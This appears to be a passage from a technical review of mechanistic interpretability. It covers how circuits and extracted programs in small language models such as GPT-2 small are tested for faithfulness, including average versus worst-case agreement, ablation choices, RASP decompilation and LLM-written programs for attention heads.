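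The researchers then simplified the models by forcing every head to attend equally to all earlier tokens. This reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but had large effects on the new strings, raising accuracy in some models and lowering it in others.

The study also gives a reason for optimism, because attention on familiar strings helped predict how a model would treat new ones. Some models had a head that attended differently to positions where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones, and these models usually followed the nesting rule on new strings. Having such a head was a useful sign even though many of these heads worked against the rule, since flattening their attention made the models more accurate. But Li and colleagues had hundreds of comparable models and knew the two likely rules in advance, which is rarely true of a large language model.

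### Tests on larger models

Friedman and colleagues note that they studied small models and simplified one part at a time, and that simplifying a whole circuit might produce larger gaps. They also built their own training data, so they knew exactly which strings were new. With a model trained on much of the web, it is often unclear which inputs are new.

Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024), in *The Heuristic Core*, found a similar problem in a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They removed about half of its parts, in practice only attention heads, while keeping its predictions as close as possible to the full model's. They did this with 12 random seeds, and all 12 reduced models came within about three percentage points of the full model's accuracy on ordinary examples. But their accuracy ranged from 4.1% to 50.2% on pairs such as "If the artist slept, the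 actor ran" and "The actor ran", where the second sentence does not follow from the first. Ordinary test scores were almost no help in predicting which reduced models would do better on these pairs.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, later tested circuits in GPT-2 small and two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They wrote several versions of four tasks, found a circuit for each version, and tried it on the others. In 43 of 136 pairs, each circuit worked about as well on the other version's prompts as the circuit found for that version. In 86 pairs only one circuit did, and in 7 neither did.

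In one task, the model reads a list of objects in boxes and must say what a certain box contains. A Qwen circuit found on questions about the first object listed scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth, where a score of 1 means matching the model. Circuits for continuing a repeated sequence transferred in every pair. These experiments test which parts a circuit includes, not how far researchers can simplify a single head. They therefore support Friedman and colleagues' general warning but don't repeat their experiment at scale.

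Some evidence suggests that refitting a surrogate to new data helps, though much more for some models than others. In *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied surrogates that rebuild a layer's values from a few of many learned directions. They adjusted the directions using about 2,000 samples of the model's internal values on the new inputs. On prompts designed to elicit made-up answers, substituting the rebuilt values changed GPT-2 small's loss by 0.041 before the adjustment and 0.002 after it. On Llama-3.1-8B, the change in loss fell only from 0.065 to 0.060. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey published in November, still lists the fidelity of such surrogates among the field's open problems.

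## Circuits in small language models, judged on average and at their worst

The circuit that GPT-2 small uses to identify who receives something in a sentence is one of the most heavily tested explanations of a language model. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found it by hand and proposed three tests for it in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Later researchers have tightened and disputed those tests. Averaged over many sentences, the circuit reproduces 87% of the model's performance, but on some individual sentences it confidently gives the wrong name where the full model gives the right one.

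### An account built from 26 attention heads

The task is called *indirect object identification*. If a sentence mentions Mary and John going to a store and then continues "John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They scored the model by how strongly it favours the right name:

F = average over sentences of log( p(right name) / p(wrong name) )

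GPT-2 small scores 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1, and rates the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of sentences.

The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some detect that "John" has appeared twice, others use this to steer attention away from "John", and a third group copies the remaining name to the output. The circuit also includes heads that make the right name less likely, and eight backup heads that take over most of the copying when the regular heads are disabled.

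To run the circuit alone, Wang and colleagues applied mean ablation to the other attention heads. They took the averages from sentences with three unrelated names and no obvious recipient. The averages therefore keep the grammar of each template but lose the information about which name is repeated. They left the MLPs running, so the circuit explains only what the attention heads contribute. Disabling all the MLPs after the first layer makes the model unable to do the task.

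### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let M be the model, C the circuit, and K a set of the circuit's heads that the tester disables. M∖K is then the model without those heads, and C∖K is the circuit without them. The three tests are:

- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
- Completeness: |F(M∖K) − F(C∖K)| should be small for every K.
- Minimality: for each head v in the circuit, there should be some K for which also removing v changes the circuit's score substantially.

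The first test measures a kind of fidelity, since it compares only the final scores. Completeness comes closer to testing how the model computes its answer, because it requires the circuit and the model to respond similarly to damage.

The circuit's score was 0.46 below the model's 3.56, or 87% of it. But the score of a smaller circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that push against the right name, differed from the model's by only 0.1. The average score therefore gave no reason to include those heads, even though they made the account more complete.

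When Wang and colleagues disabled random sets of heads, or all the heads of one kind, the circuit's score stayed close to the model's. They then searched for damaging sets one head at a time, and found some that widened the gap between the two scores to as much as 3.09, almost as large as the model's original score. Most of these sets mixed heads of different kinds and had no obvious interpretation. The circuit did better on minimality. For every head in the circuit, they found a set of other heads such that, with that set disabled, removing the head changed the circuit's score by at least 1% of the model's original score.

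Backup heads are hard to find because either group of heads can copy the name, as in a logical "or". Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) analyse this in terms of logic gates in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. As in the earlier example of two parts that copy the same bit, a researcher who removes parts one at a time can remove either part without effect, but must then keep the other. The opposite procedure starts from a run on a corrupted input and restores parts one at a time. It finds both parts, because restoring either one changes the output. But it can miss parts that work only together, so Chen and colleagues combine the two procedures.

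A simpler test of completeness is to remove the circuit and check how far the model's performance falls. This avoids a search over sets of heads, but the result depends on the method of removal. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, found that replacing the indirect-object circuit's values with those from another input lowered performance more than replacing the values in the entire model. The effect disappeared when they set the values to zero instead.

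### A million pairs of inputs

An average can look good even if the circuit fails badly on a small group of inputs, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso measured the whole range of disagreement for this circuit and two others in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024).

The *docstring* circuit is part of a four-layer transformer with no MLPs. A docstring is a note at the top of a Python function that describes its parameters in order. If a function's parameters include "current", "text" and "port", and the docstring has already described "current" and "text", the model should predict "port". The *greater-than* circuit is part of GPT-2 small. After "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16", the model should continue with a number from 95 to 99.

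For each circuit, the researchers drew 1,000 clean inputs and 1,000 corrupted ones and combined them into a million pairs. Connections inside the circuit carried values from the clean input, and all others carried values from the corrupted input. The score is the KL divergence between the model's and the circuit's next-word probabilities.

| Circuit | Pairing of inputs | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
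|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Free | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Indirect object | Matched | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | Free | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Docstring | Matched | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | Free | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Greater-than | Matched | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

If the model is certain of a word, a divergence of 0.59 means the circuit gives that word a probability of about 55%. At 5.15 the probability is about 0.6%, and at 8.83 it is about 0.015%.

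With free pairing, any clean input could be combined with any corrupted one. In the worst indirect-object pair, the circuit received "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to", while the rest of the model used values from a sentence about Samuel, Adam and Daniel that mentioned a garden and a drink. The full model's top answer was "Tiffany", and the circuit's was "them".

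Six of the ten worst indirect-object pairs involved a kiss or a necklace, and the other four involved a basketball. The data contain only eight objects, so chance alone would produce about two or three pairs with a kiss or a necklace. The ten pairs are not independent, since the sentence in which Justin gives Erica a kiss accounts for four of them, so the researchers also grouped all the inputs by object. At the extremes, the circuit again did especially badly on inputs with kisses and necklaces, though it also did so on some other combinations of object and place. The researchers suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit may become active when a sentence is about romance, but they did not identify those parts.

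Seven of the ten worst docstring pairs shared the same corrupted input, a function whose parameters included "file", "filename" and "files". On these pairs, the circuit tended to predict "file", a word absent from the clean input. Some component outside the circuit presumably carries this information. The researchers could not statistically confirm any general explanation of which docstring inputs the circuit fails on.

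The greater-than circuit held up much better. Even in its ten worst pairs, its top answer was the same as the model's. The worst cases also had a simple, predictable explanation. The corrupted years all end in 01, which allows nearly any two-digit continuation, while a year such as 1694 allows only five. Values from the corrupted input therefore distort the answer most when the clean year is late in its century.

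### Were the pairs too harsh?

The researchers who found these circuits used more closely matched pairs. In the indirect-object task, the corrupted sentence kept the same place and object and changed only the names. Free pairing therefore tests whether the circuits work under conditions that the researchers had not claimed to cover.

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso reply that the published explanation gives places and objects no role. If the model finds the recipient by detecting the repeated name, it shouldn't matter whether the heads outside the circuit carry information about a drink or a basketball. This is a good argument against the claim that the circuit contains everything relevant to choosing the name, but it is weaker when applied to the KL scores, which cover every possible next word. Information about the object could reasonably affect how likely "the" or "them" is, even if the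 model chooses between the two names exactly as Wang and colleagues describe.

Another reason for caution about the free-pairing scores is that in two of the ten worst indirect-object pairs, the circuit's top answer in the published outputs ("Allison" or "Erica") is the same as the model's. This is hard to reconcile with divergences above 13.

The matched results are therefore the fairer test. Matching reduces the indirect-object circuit's mean divergence by almost nine-tenths, but its maximum by only two-fifths. The worst matched pair is more than 15 standard deviations from the mean, compared with fewer than 6 for free pairing. In one of the worst sentences, Stephen and Jacob are enjoying themselves at a house, and the sentence ends "Jacob gave a necklace to". The model's top answer is "Stephen", while the circuit's is "Jacob", to which it assigns more than 600 times the probability of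 its next choice. Seven of the ten worst matched pairs that the researchers list involve a kiss or a necklace.

The greater-than circuit's maximum falls to 0.60, so the two distributions stay fairly close on every matched pair. But after a sentence about sanctions that began in 1520, the model's most likely continuations are 30, 25 and 40, while the circuit's are 21, 23 and 22. All six are valid. The circuit reproduces the rule that the second year must be later, but not the model's apparent bias towards round numbers.

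A sample of a million pairs can bound a high percentile but not the true maximum. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a way to prove that a circuit stays within a tolerance of the model throughout a continuous region of inputs, such as all small changes to a set of examples.

### Changing the ablation changes the score

The 87% figure also depends on choices unrelated to which heads are in the circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six such choices, including whether to ablate whole components or single connections, which replacement values to use, and whether to treat each token position separately. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made the same six choices.

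They then retested the indirect-object circuit. Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. When they treated each token position separately, which best matches the circuit as Wang and colleagues described it, the median score was well over 100%. Scores were lower with resample ablation than with mean ablation, and lower when they ablated at every token position than when they treated positions separately. The score also rose as they used more sentences to calculate the averages for mean ablation.

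The result also depends on whether the scores are averaged before or after computing the percentage recovered. Suppose the model scores 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, while the circuit scores 3 and 2. The average scores are equal, so by that measure the circuit recovers 100%. But it recovers 75% on the first sentence and 200% on the second, which average to 137.5%. Wang and colleagues compared the average scores, and Miller and colleagues found that averaging the percentages would have given a substantially higher result.

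Tests of a circuit for recalling which sport an athlete plays show how the replacement values can determine the result. When Miller and colleagues applied mean ablation to the whole model, it picked the right sport out of three about a third of the time, the same as random guessing. With resample ablation, it was never right, because the replacement values came from an athlete who played a different sport and so put the wrong answer into the model.

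Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation method partly defines the task. Zero ablation also removes the information that the next word should be a name, so a circuit must include the parts that compute it. Mean ablation preserves that information because it is the same in every sentence, so a circuit only needs the parts that determine which name comes next. They showed this on tiny transformers made by compiling a known program into weights. Three automatic search methods had appeared to make mistakes on these models because the supposedly correct circuit assumed zero ablation while the searches used resample ablation. When the ablation methods matched, all three searches found the correct circuit exactly.

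### Stricter statistical tests

Shi and colleagues set up pass-or-fail tests for circuits, because a percentage such as 87% doesn't establish how good a circuit should be. They used a compiled transformer to check that a true circuit could pass the tests.

Their equivalence test measures how often the circuit scores higher than the model on the same input. If the two are equivalent, this should happen about half the time, and the researchers allowed anything between 40% and 60%. To test independence, they removed the circuit and checked whether the remainder's scores were still related to the model's. To test minimality, they added random connections to the circuit and measured how much difference removing one made. A connection in the original circuit counted as unnecessary if removing it made no more difference than that.

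| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Removing about 20% of the connections in the indirect-object circuit, or about 50% of those in the greater-than circuit, had little effect on how well the circuit matched the model. Wang and colleagues' minimality test had found a use for every head, but they tested whole heads, and a head can be necessary even if many of its connections are not. They could also choose which other heads to disable.

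The greater-than circuit failed all of these tests despite having by far the smallest worst-case divergence. This can happen because the equivalence test ignores the size of a difference. A circuit fails if it always scores very slightly below the model, but passes if it scores far above the model on half the inputs and far below it on the rest. The test is therefore useful for detecting a consistent bias but gives little information about the worst case.

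Shi and colleagues also found that the indirect-object and greater-than circuits matched the model significantly better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. So the discovered circuits are far from arbitrary, even though they fall short of the ideal.

### Extreme scores on single sentences

Miller and colleagues found that the indirect-object circuit's score varied widely between sentences. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent. They concluded that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual inputs.

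*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) argues that the extreme scores are mostly harmless. Each score is the circuit's effect as a percentage of the model's effect, which can be close to zero. If the model favours the right name by 0.01 and the circuit favours it by 0.5, the circuit scores 5,000%, although neither favours it strongly.

The tests used GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M on three tasks, including choosing a singular or plural verb. Each circuit was found for a single sentence, so poor scores could not result from averaging over different sentences. The scores still varied greatly. For one sentence, a circuit with 31 connections missed the model's effect by 27%, but some larger circuits missed it by about 8,000%. Sentences with the worst percentages usually had very small effects in the full model, and the absolute gap between the circuit and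 the model tended to be smaller on those sentences.

This convincingly explains the extreme percentages and is a good reason not to treat them as evidence of a worst case. It doesn't explain the worst KL divergences, which involve no such division. On the sentence about Stephen and Jacob, the model and the circuit strongly favour different names.

### One task, several circuits

A circuit might also fail on some inputs because the model handles them differently. Wu and colleagues found that in GPT-2 small, the templates for the verb task fell into two groups, and circuits from different groups shared almost no connections. They saw similar differences between templates in the other tasks. Since people can phrase a task in countless ways, they doubt that researchers can find one circuit that covers every phrasing. Training models with few connections did not clearly solve the problem.

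They also found that circuits changed when they drew new sentences from the same templates, though an improved method for ranking connections reduced these changes. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that replacing a few examples with equivalent ones can produce an entirely different circuit, and offers a method for identifying components guaranteed to stay in the circuit after such edits.

But two circuits can share few connections and still do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested this with a copying task, in which the model sees "A B C D", some other tokens and then "A B C", and must predict "D". The researchers extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using tokens that were rare, common or in between in the training data. The circuits for rare tokens were larger and contained different connections, but connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common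 ones, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most of the token groups were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. As a check, the researchers ran the same tests on small transformers trained to use two different rules, and the tests did detect the difference.

Their results also depended on how they ran the circuits. Keeping every outgoing connection of each selected component, instead of only the selected connections, raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. The accuracy reported for a circuit of a few connections can therefore depend on many connections outside it.

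The best way to tell whether two circuits differ meaningfully is to run each on the other's inputs. Rai and colleagues did this for variants of the indirect-object task, such as sentences with three people instead of two. Both circuits worked on the other's variant in only 3 of 21 pairs, only one did in 14, and neither did in 4. Failure to transfer is better evidence of different mechanisms than a lack of shared connections, although it still depends on the ablation.

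They also showed that a good average score can hide the fact that a circuit combines two mechanisms. They mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box, and searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B. It scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, where 1 means matching the model. A circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and one found on boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. Almost all the connections in the mixed circuit also appeared in one or both of the separate circuits.

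### Matching the model's mistakes

GPT-2 small gets the indirect object wrong in fewer than 1% of sentences. A circuit could therefore match it on more than 99% of sentences while never reproducing a mistake. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, measured agreement separately for the model's right and wrong answers:

agreement when right = Pr( C(x) = M(x), given that M(x) is correct )

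agreement when wrong = Pr( C(x) = M(x), given that M(x) is incorrect )

In their version of the faithfulness test, Wang and colleagues' circuit recovered 95.6% of the model's average score under mean ablation. It agreed with the model on 99.5% of the cases the model got right but only 15.2% of those it got wrong. Because there are only two names to choose from, the circuit gave the correct name in the other 85% or so of the model's mistakes. Three circuits found by automatic methods matched between 11.4% and 41.7% of the mistakes, although all three methods were set up to match the model's probabilities rather than the correct answers.

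One possible explanation is that the model's mistakes are close calls, which any small change can reverse. When Zhang and colleagues compared mistakes with correct answers that were equally close, the gap shrank or disappeared in some larger models, but not for indirect objects. The rarity of mistakes doesn't fully explain the gap either. When Google's Gemma-2 answered hard science questions, 38% of the examples used to find the circuit were mistakes, yet a circuit with 1% of the connections still matched 80.3% of right answers and only 54.4% of wrong ones.

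A small gap between a circuit's agreement with the model on right answers and on wrong ones doesn't always mean the circuit reproduces the model well. Under mean ablation, the hand-built docstring circuit matched 77.1% of the model's right answers and 35.8% of its wrong ones. Under resample ablation, the gap nearly closed, but mainly because agreement on right answers fell to 47.2%.

For indirect objects, the researchers got the circuit to reproduce many of the model's mistakes. They made 63 additions, each restoring a selected head at a particular token position, and tested the larger circuit on 26,000 new sentences, 225 of which the model got wrong. Agreement on mistakes rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on right answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Random additions of similar size did worse, as did shifting the circuit's answers towards the wrong name. The original circuit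 had therefore left out parts that help cause the mistakes.

### What a high average supports

Wang and colleagues used their circuit to predict that a second mention of Mary would make the model make more errors, a weakness that Nainani and colleagues later studied. Adding a sentence that mentioned her again raised the share of wrong answers from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the share was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found this weakness without the circuit, but the circuit correctly predicted the direction of the change.

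A high average can support predictions of this kind. It is evidence that, for these templates and this kind of ablation, the selected heads carry much of the information the task needs. It doesn't justify using the circuit to predict the model's answer to a particular sentence. It is even weaker grounds for explaining a particular mistake, because when GPT-2 small names the wrong person, the circuit usually names the right one.

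The greater-than circuit supports a stronger claim because its maximum error is low as well as its average. On sentences from the tested template, it could reasonably be used to predict that the model will continue with a later year, though not which one. The indirect-object circuit is less reliable even on its own template, where mentioning a necklace or a kiss can be enough to make it name the wrong person.

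## Programs that stand in for a transformer or its attention heads

A circuit lists the parts of a model that matter for a task, but someone still has to work out what each part does. Most circuits also apply to only one sentence template and length, because their connections join particular positions in the text. A program states each operation explicitly, and the same few lines can process inputs of different lengths. Like the decision trees that researchers extracted from classifiers, it can also run alongside the model on new inputs.

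Tracr (Lindner et al., 2023) compiles human-written programs into transformer weights. In *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023), Friedman, Wettig and Chen trained modified transformers that can be converted automatically into readable programs. MIPS (Michaud et al., 2024) extracts code from recurrent networks, which read their input one step at a time. In 2026, two groups extracted programs from ordinary transformers. One rewrote entire small models as programs, and the other wrote Python functions for individual attention heads in language models.

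### Translating every path through a model

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, begin with an exact translation. Their target language, D-RASP, is a version of RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. It has four main operations:

- *select* scores how well each pair of positions matches, as an attention head does with queries and keys;
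- *aggregate* turns these scores into shares of attention and averages information from the positions accordingly;
- an *element-wise operation* transforms the information at each position separately, as an MLP does;
- *project* converts the result into scores for the possible next tokens.

A program starts with two variables at each position, the token and the position number. The model's residual stream mixes these, but the translation keeps them apart. A head in the first layer therefore needs four select lines, which compare tokens with tokens, tokens with positions, positions with tokens, and positions with positions. It also needs two aggregate lines, one for tokens and one for positions. Later layers do the same with all the variables created so far.

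Huang and colleagues proved that the resulting program gives exactly the same outputs as the model, provided that a fixed rescaling can replace *layer normalisation* without changing the model's answers. Transformers use layer normalisation to rescale each token's numbers by an amount that depends on how spread out those numbers are.

The exact program is usually far too long to read. In a model with four layers of four heads, the number of variables grows tenfold with each layer, from 2 before the first to 2,000 before the fourth. Each head in the fourth layer needs four million select lines, one for every pair of variables. The whole program, at 16,201,616 lines, has full coverage but explains no more than a table of every loan decision would.

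### Pruning and simplifying

To shorten the program, the researchers put an adjustable gate on each connection and train the gates to minimise

KL(model ‖ pruned program) + λ · (expected number of connections kept)

Closing a gate replaces a value with a constant chosen by Li and Janson's optimal ablation method. A larger λ produces a shorter program that matches the model less closely. The researchers remove large groups of connections before considering individual lines, so they never have to write out all 16 million. The same training finds the fixed rescaling that replaces layer normalisation.

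They then try to replace each remaining operation with a *primitive*, a simple operation from a prepared library. For instance, if a learned table of scores nearly always selects the previous position, the primitive "select the previous position" can take its place. Another primitive keeps only the largest number in a list.

On the task of naming the most frequent letter in a string, the method reduced the 16-million-line program to three lines. It also reduced the 56-line translation of a one-layer model trained on the same task to an equivalent three lines. The short program averages all the tokens to get each letter's share of the string, then outputs the letter with the largest share.

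Across the published programs, primitives replaced 34% of select operations, 30% of project operations and 19% of MLP operations. The other operations are still learned tables of numbers or small neural networks, and a person has to infer what they do from charts of their inputs and outputs.

### The 90% pass mark

Huang and colleagues score a program by its *match accuracy*:

match accuracy = Pr over x ( the program and the model make the same top prediction at every trained position in x )

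A trained position is one where the model had to give an answer during training. In a sorting task, these are the positions in the sorted list, not the unsorted list before it. An extraction succeeds if match accuracy is at least 90%, a threshold the researchers say they based on common sense. They then choose the shortest program that passes.

Match accuracy is a form of counterfactual coverage in which the queries are plain inputs. Long answers are harder to match, because a single different token makes the whole input count as a failure. If disagreements were independent and equally likely at every position, a program that sorts 100 numbers would have to match about 99.9% of the model's predictions to pass. A program that names the most frequent letter makes only one prediction per string, so it can pass by matching 90% of them. The measure is lenient in one respect, because it compares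 only top choices.

The researchers use interventions to find a program but not to score it, so a high match accuracy is evidence of fidelity only. The evidence of faithfulness comes from how they build the program, since each line is derived from a particular head or MLP in the model. This correspondence is imperfect, though, because the method also trains new constants and sometimes new small MLPs to keep the outputs the same.

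### A recovered program for nested brackets

One of the models learned strings with a single type of bracket, nested at most four deep. At each position, it had to say which tokens could come next: an opening bracket, a closing bracket or the end of the string. The recovered program works as follows:

1. Average all the tokens so far, to get the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and start markers.
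2. Feed these shares into a small neural network, which gives each possible next token a score.
3. Allow every token with a positive score.

No primitive matched the network in step 2, so the researchers inspected its outputs on sample inputs and found that it allows an opening bracket if fewer than four brackets are open, a closing bracket if at least one is open, and the end of the string if none is. The bracket shares alone don't determine how many brackets are open, but every string has exactly one start marker, so the network can compare the difference between the shares of opening and closing brackets with the start marker's share. If the difference is less than four times the start marker's share, fewer than four brackets are open.

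The version of the program that contains the small network matched the model on 99% of inputs. That figure does not apply to the three readable rules alone. The rules define the task exactly, so they agree with the model wherever the model is right. Its accuracy was 100% on strings of up to 100 tokens and 98.3% on strings of 101 to 150. The rules would therefore also be an excellent surrogate on these inputs, but they would reproduce none of the model's mistakes.

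Another program copies a list with no repeated items, using the induction mechanism that Redwood Research tested in a small language model. A circuit for this task would need connections from the output to every position where the matching token might be, while the program needs one comparison that works at any position.

### Which models yielded programs

The researchers trained their models on inputs of up to 50 tokens, then extracted and tested programs on inputs of up to 150. A model counted as generalising if it was at least 90% accurate on lengths from 101 to 150.

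| Type of task | Tasks where a model generalised | Of these, tasks that yielded a program | Tasks where no model generalised | Of these, tasks that yielded a program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, such as sorting and copying | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages (sets of strings defined by exact rules) | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

In total, 22 models passed, because some tasks had more than one. Their final programs had an average match accuracy of 95%. The researchers tried many settings for each task and kept the model that generalised best, so this figure isn't a success rate for transformers in general.

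In this main comparison, extraction produced no program from any model that failed on longer inputs. The result supports an earlier conjecture that transformers generalise to longer inputs when a short RASP program can solve the task. Extraction worked worst on the models that fail unpredictably, which may be the ones that most need explaining.

Some models generalise without yielding a program. Five formal-language models were 100% accurate at every length tested, but no fixed rescaling could replace their layer normalisation. One of the five handled brackets nested up to three deep, although the method worked for depths of 2, 4 and 12. A failed extraction can therefore reflect a limit of the method, and doesn't prove that the model lacks a simple algorithm.

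When the researchers retrained models from different random starting points, some that did not generalise still yielded programs. One task was to find the more common bit in each of three interleaved strings. None of the ten models retrained for this task generalised, but two yielded programs.

A model's answers on inputs it can't handle may be erratic, so requiring a program to match the model on long inputs could make extraction harder. Huang and colleagues tested this with six models that were at least 99.4% accurate up to 50 tokens but did poorly beyond 100. When they required a match only up to 50 tokens, they could extract programs from three of the six. That range would be a reasonable declared domain for those programs, but they still couldn't explain why the models fail on longer inputs, because they don't match the models there. The other three models had almost no match even on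 short inputs, so a model can be nearly perfect on familiar lengths and still be hard to simplify in this way.

In some tests, programs were more consistent across models than circuits were. Pruning ten models trained to name the most frequent letter produced seven different circuits, but all ten models yielded the same program. If a different head does the same job, the circuit changes but the program stays the same.

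Extraction can also reveal differences between models that behave alike. The researchers took two snapshots of a model as it learned to copy lists in which single items may repeat but adjacent pairs do not. Both snapshots copied almost perfectly. The program extracted from the earlier snapshot matched the current and previous tokens separately and added the results, while the program from the later snapshot combined three neighbouring tokens before matching.

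### What the remaining 10% may contain

A program can pass while disagreeing with the model on one input in ten. The paper doesn't break down the inputs on which its programs and models disagree, though their distribution affects where a program can stand in for its model. For most tasks, the test inputs were spread evenly over lengths up to 150 tokens. A program could therefore match the model on every input up to 135 tokens, disagree on every longer one, and still pass. If the same number of disagreements were scattered at random, the program could be wrong at any length. Reporting match accuracy separately for each range of lengths would distinguish these cases.

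The sorting program matched the model on 90% of lists. It also sorted 90% of lists correctly, while the model sorted about 99% correctly, so nearly all the disagreements must be lists that the model sorts correctly and the program does not. Someone who relied on the program would therefore expect the model to make mistakes that it doesn't make. The circuit for indirect objects had the opposite fault, because it often gave the right name where GPT-2 small gave the wrong one.

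Two of the published programs fall below the pass mark, though both passed before their learned operations were replaced with primitives. The replacement lowered accuracy from 92% to 80% for a program on the interleaved strings, and from 94% to 86% for one on a counting task. The more readable version of a program can therefore be less accurate, so readers need the accuracy of the version they are shown.

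Random test inputs may also miss unusual cases. One of the formal languages requires the model to track the most recent occurrence of certain symbols, which earlier researchers had found transformers struggle to do perfectly. The model here scored 100% at every length, and Huang and colleagues suggest this may be because they didn't design especially hard test strings. Match accuracy can also miss rare exceptions, such as the code 7Q in the loan model. This is one reason to check programs with an automatic solver as well as with samples.

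### Python for individual attention heads

Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a simple program could capture a whole language model, because such models learn from extremely varied text. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, set a narrower goal. They look for programs that predict where each attention head in a language model attends. The method has four steps:

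1. Record a head's attention on sentences from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories.
2. Give a summary of the strongest links between tokens to another language model, mainly Claude Sonnet 4, and ask for a Python function that predicts the pattern from the sentence alone.
3. Score the function, show the language model the best and worst predictions, and ask for one revision.
4. Pool the functions written for all the heads, and give each head the one that fits it best.

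The functions can use standard language-processing tools, so a program could make each word attend to the word it depends on grammatically. The final library had 1,664 programs, one for each head in four models, and cost about $150 to produce.

The score is the overlap between the real attention pattern A and the predicted pattern P:

overlap = Σ min(A, P) / Σ max(A, P), summed over all pairs of tokens

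Suppose a head gives 70% of its attention to the first token and 30% to the previous one, and the program gives 100% to the first. The smaller of the two values at each token add up to 0.7 and the larger add up to 1.3, so the overlap is 0.7/1.3, or about 54%. This is lower than the 70% of attention that the program places correctly.

The mean overlap of the best program was 69% for the heads of GPT-2 small, 74% for TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and 79% for Llama-3B (3 billion). An overlap of 69% corresponds to placing roughly 82% of the attention correctly, and 79% to roughly 88%. An appendix to the paper gives lower means for GPT-2 small (61%) and TinyLlama (67%). The programs fitted BERT much less well. BERT's heads can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, which may make their patterns harder to describe.

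Pooling the programs made a large difference. According to the appendix, the program written for a particular head had a mean overlap of only 46% in GPT-2 and 28% in TinyLlama. A program written for another head fitted better in 96% of cases for GPT-2 and nearly all cases for TinyLlama. Claude was therefore not very good at describing a head from that head's attention patterns, but the pool contained general patterns that fitted many heads.

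Many of the best-fitting programs are also very simple. A large share of heads attend mostly to the first token, so a program that always attends there gets a high score. Hayes and colleagues note that some heads in Llama-3B mainly attend to the first token but occasionally do something else. If a head did something else on 5% of tokens, the simple program would still have an overlap of about 90%, even though it would miss the only cases where the head did anything distinctive.

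### Replacing heads and deleting them

A high overlap doesn't show that a program captures what affects the model's behaviour, so the researchers ran the models with the programs' attention patterns in place of the ones the heads would have computed. The heads' learned weights still determined what information they passed on from the tokens they attended to, so the programs stand in for only half of what a head does.

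The researchers replaced attention heads with programs, starting with the heads that the programs fit best, and measured *perplexity*, the exponential of the average loss. A model with a perplexity of 10 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. On TinyStories, replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16%, which corresponds to an increase of about 0.15 in average loss. These heads were the easiest to replace, and the text was the same kind that Claude had seen when writing the programs.

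Hayes and colleagues compared this with two controls. In the first, each head received a program from the wrong category, such as a grammatical program for a head that attends to the first token. Perplexity rose by more than 1,000% within the first 5% to 10% of heads replaced. This shows that the choice of program matters, but the control is easy to beat because a head with the wrong program sends the model information from the wrong tokens, which can do more harm than sending nothing.

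The more important control is zero ablation, which in effect deletes the head. If deleting the head hurts the model's performance no more than replacing it with a program does, that performance is no evidence that the program explains what the head contributes.

| Model | Perplexity on TinyStories | Question-answering tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Programs better than deletion at every level tested | About equal until roughly half the heads |
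| TinyLlama | About equal until roughly a quarter of the heads, then programs better | About equal until roughly a third of the heads |
| Llama-3B | Programs better than deletion at every level tested | Programs generally better |

In TinyLlama, replacing up to a quarter of the heads with programs worked about as well as removing them. The researchers suggest that these heads mostly attend to the first token and contribute little. The programs may still describe correctly where the heads attend, but a reader could ignore those heads and predict the model's performance equally well. The programs did better than removal once the researchers reached heads that contributed more.

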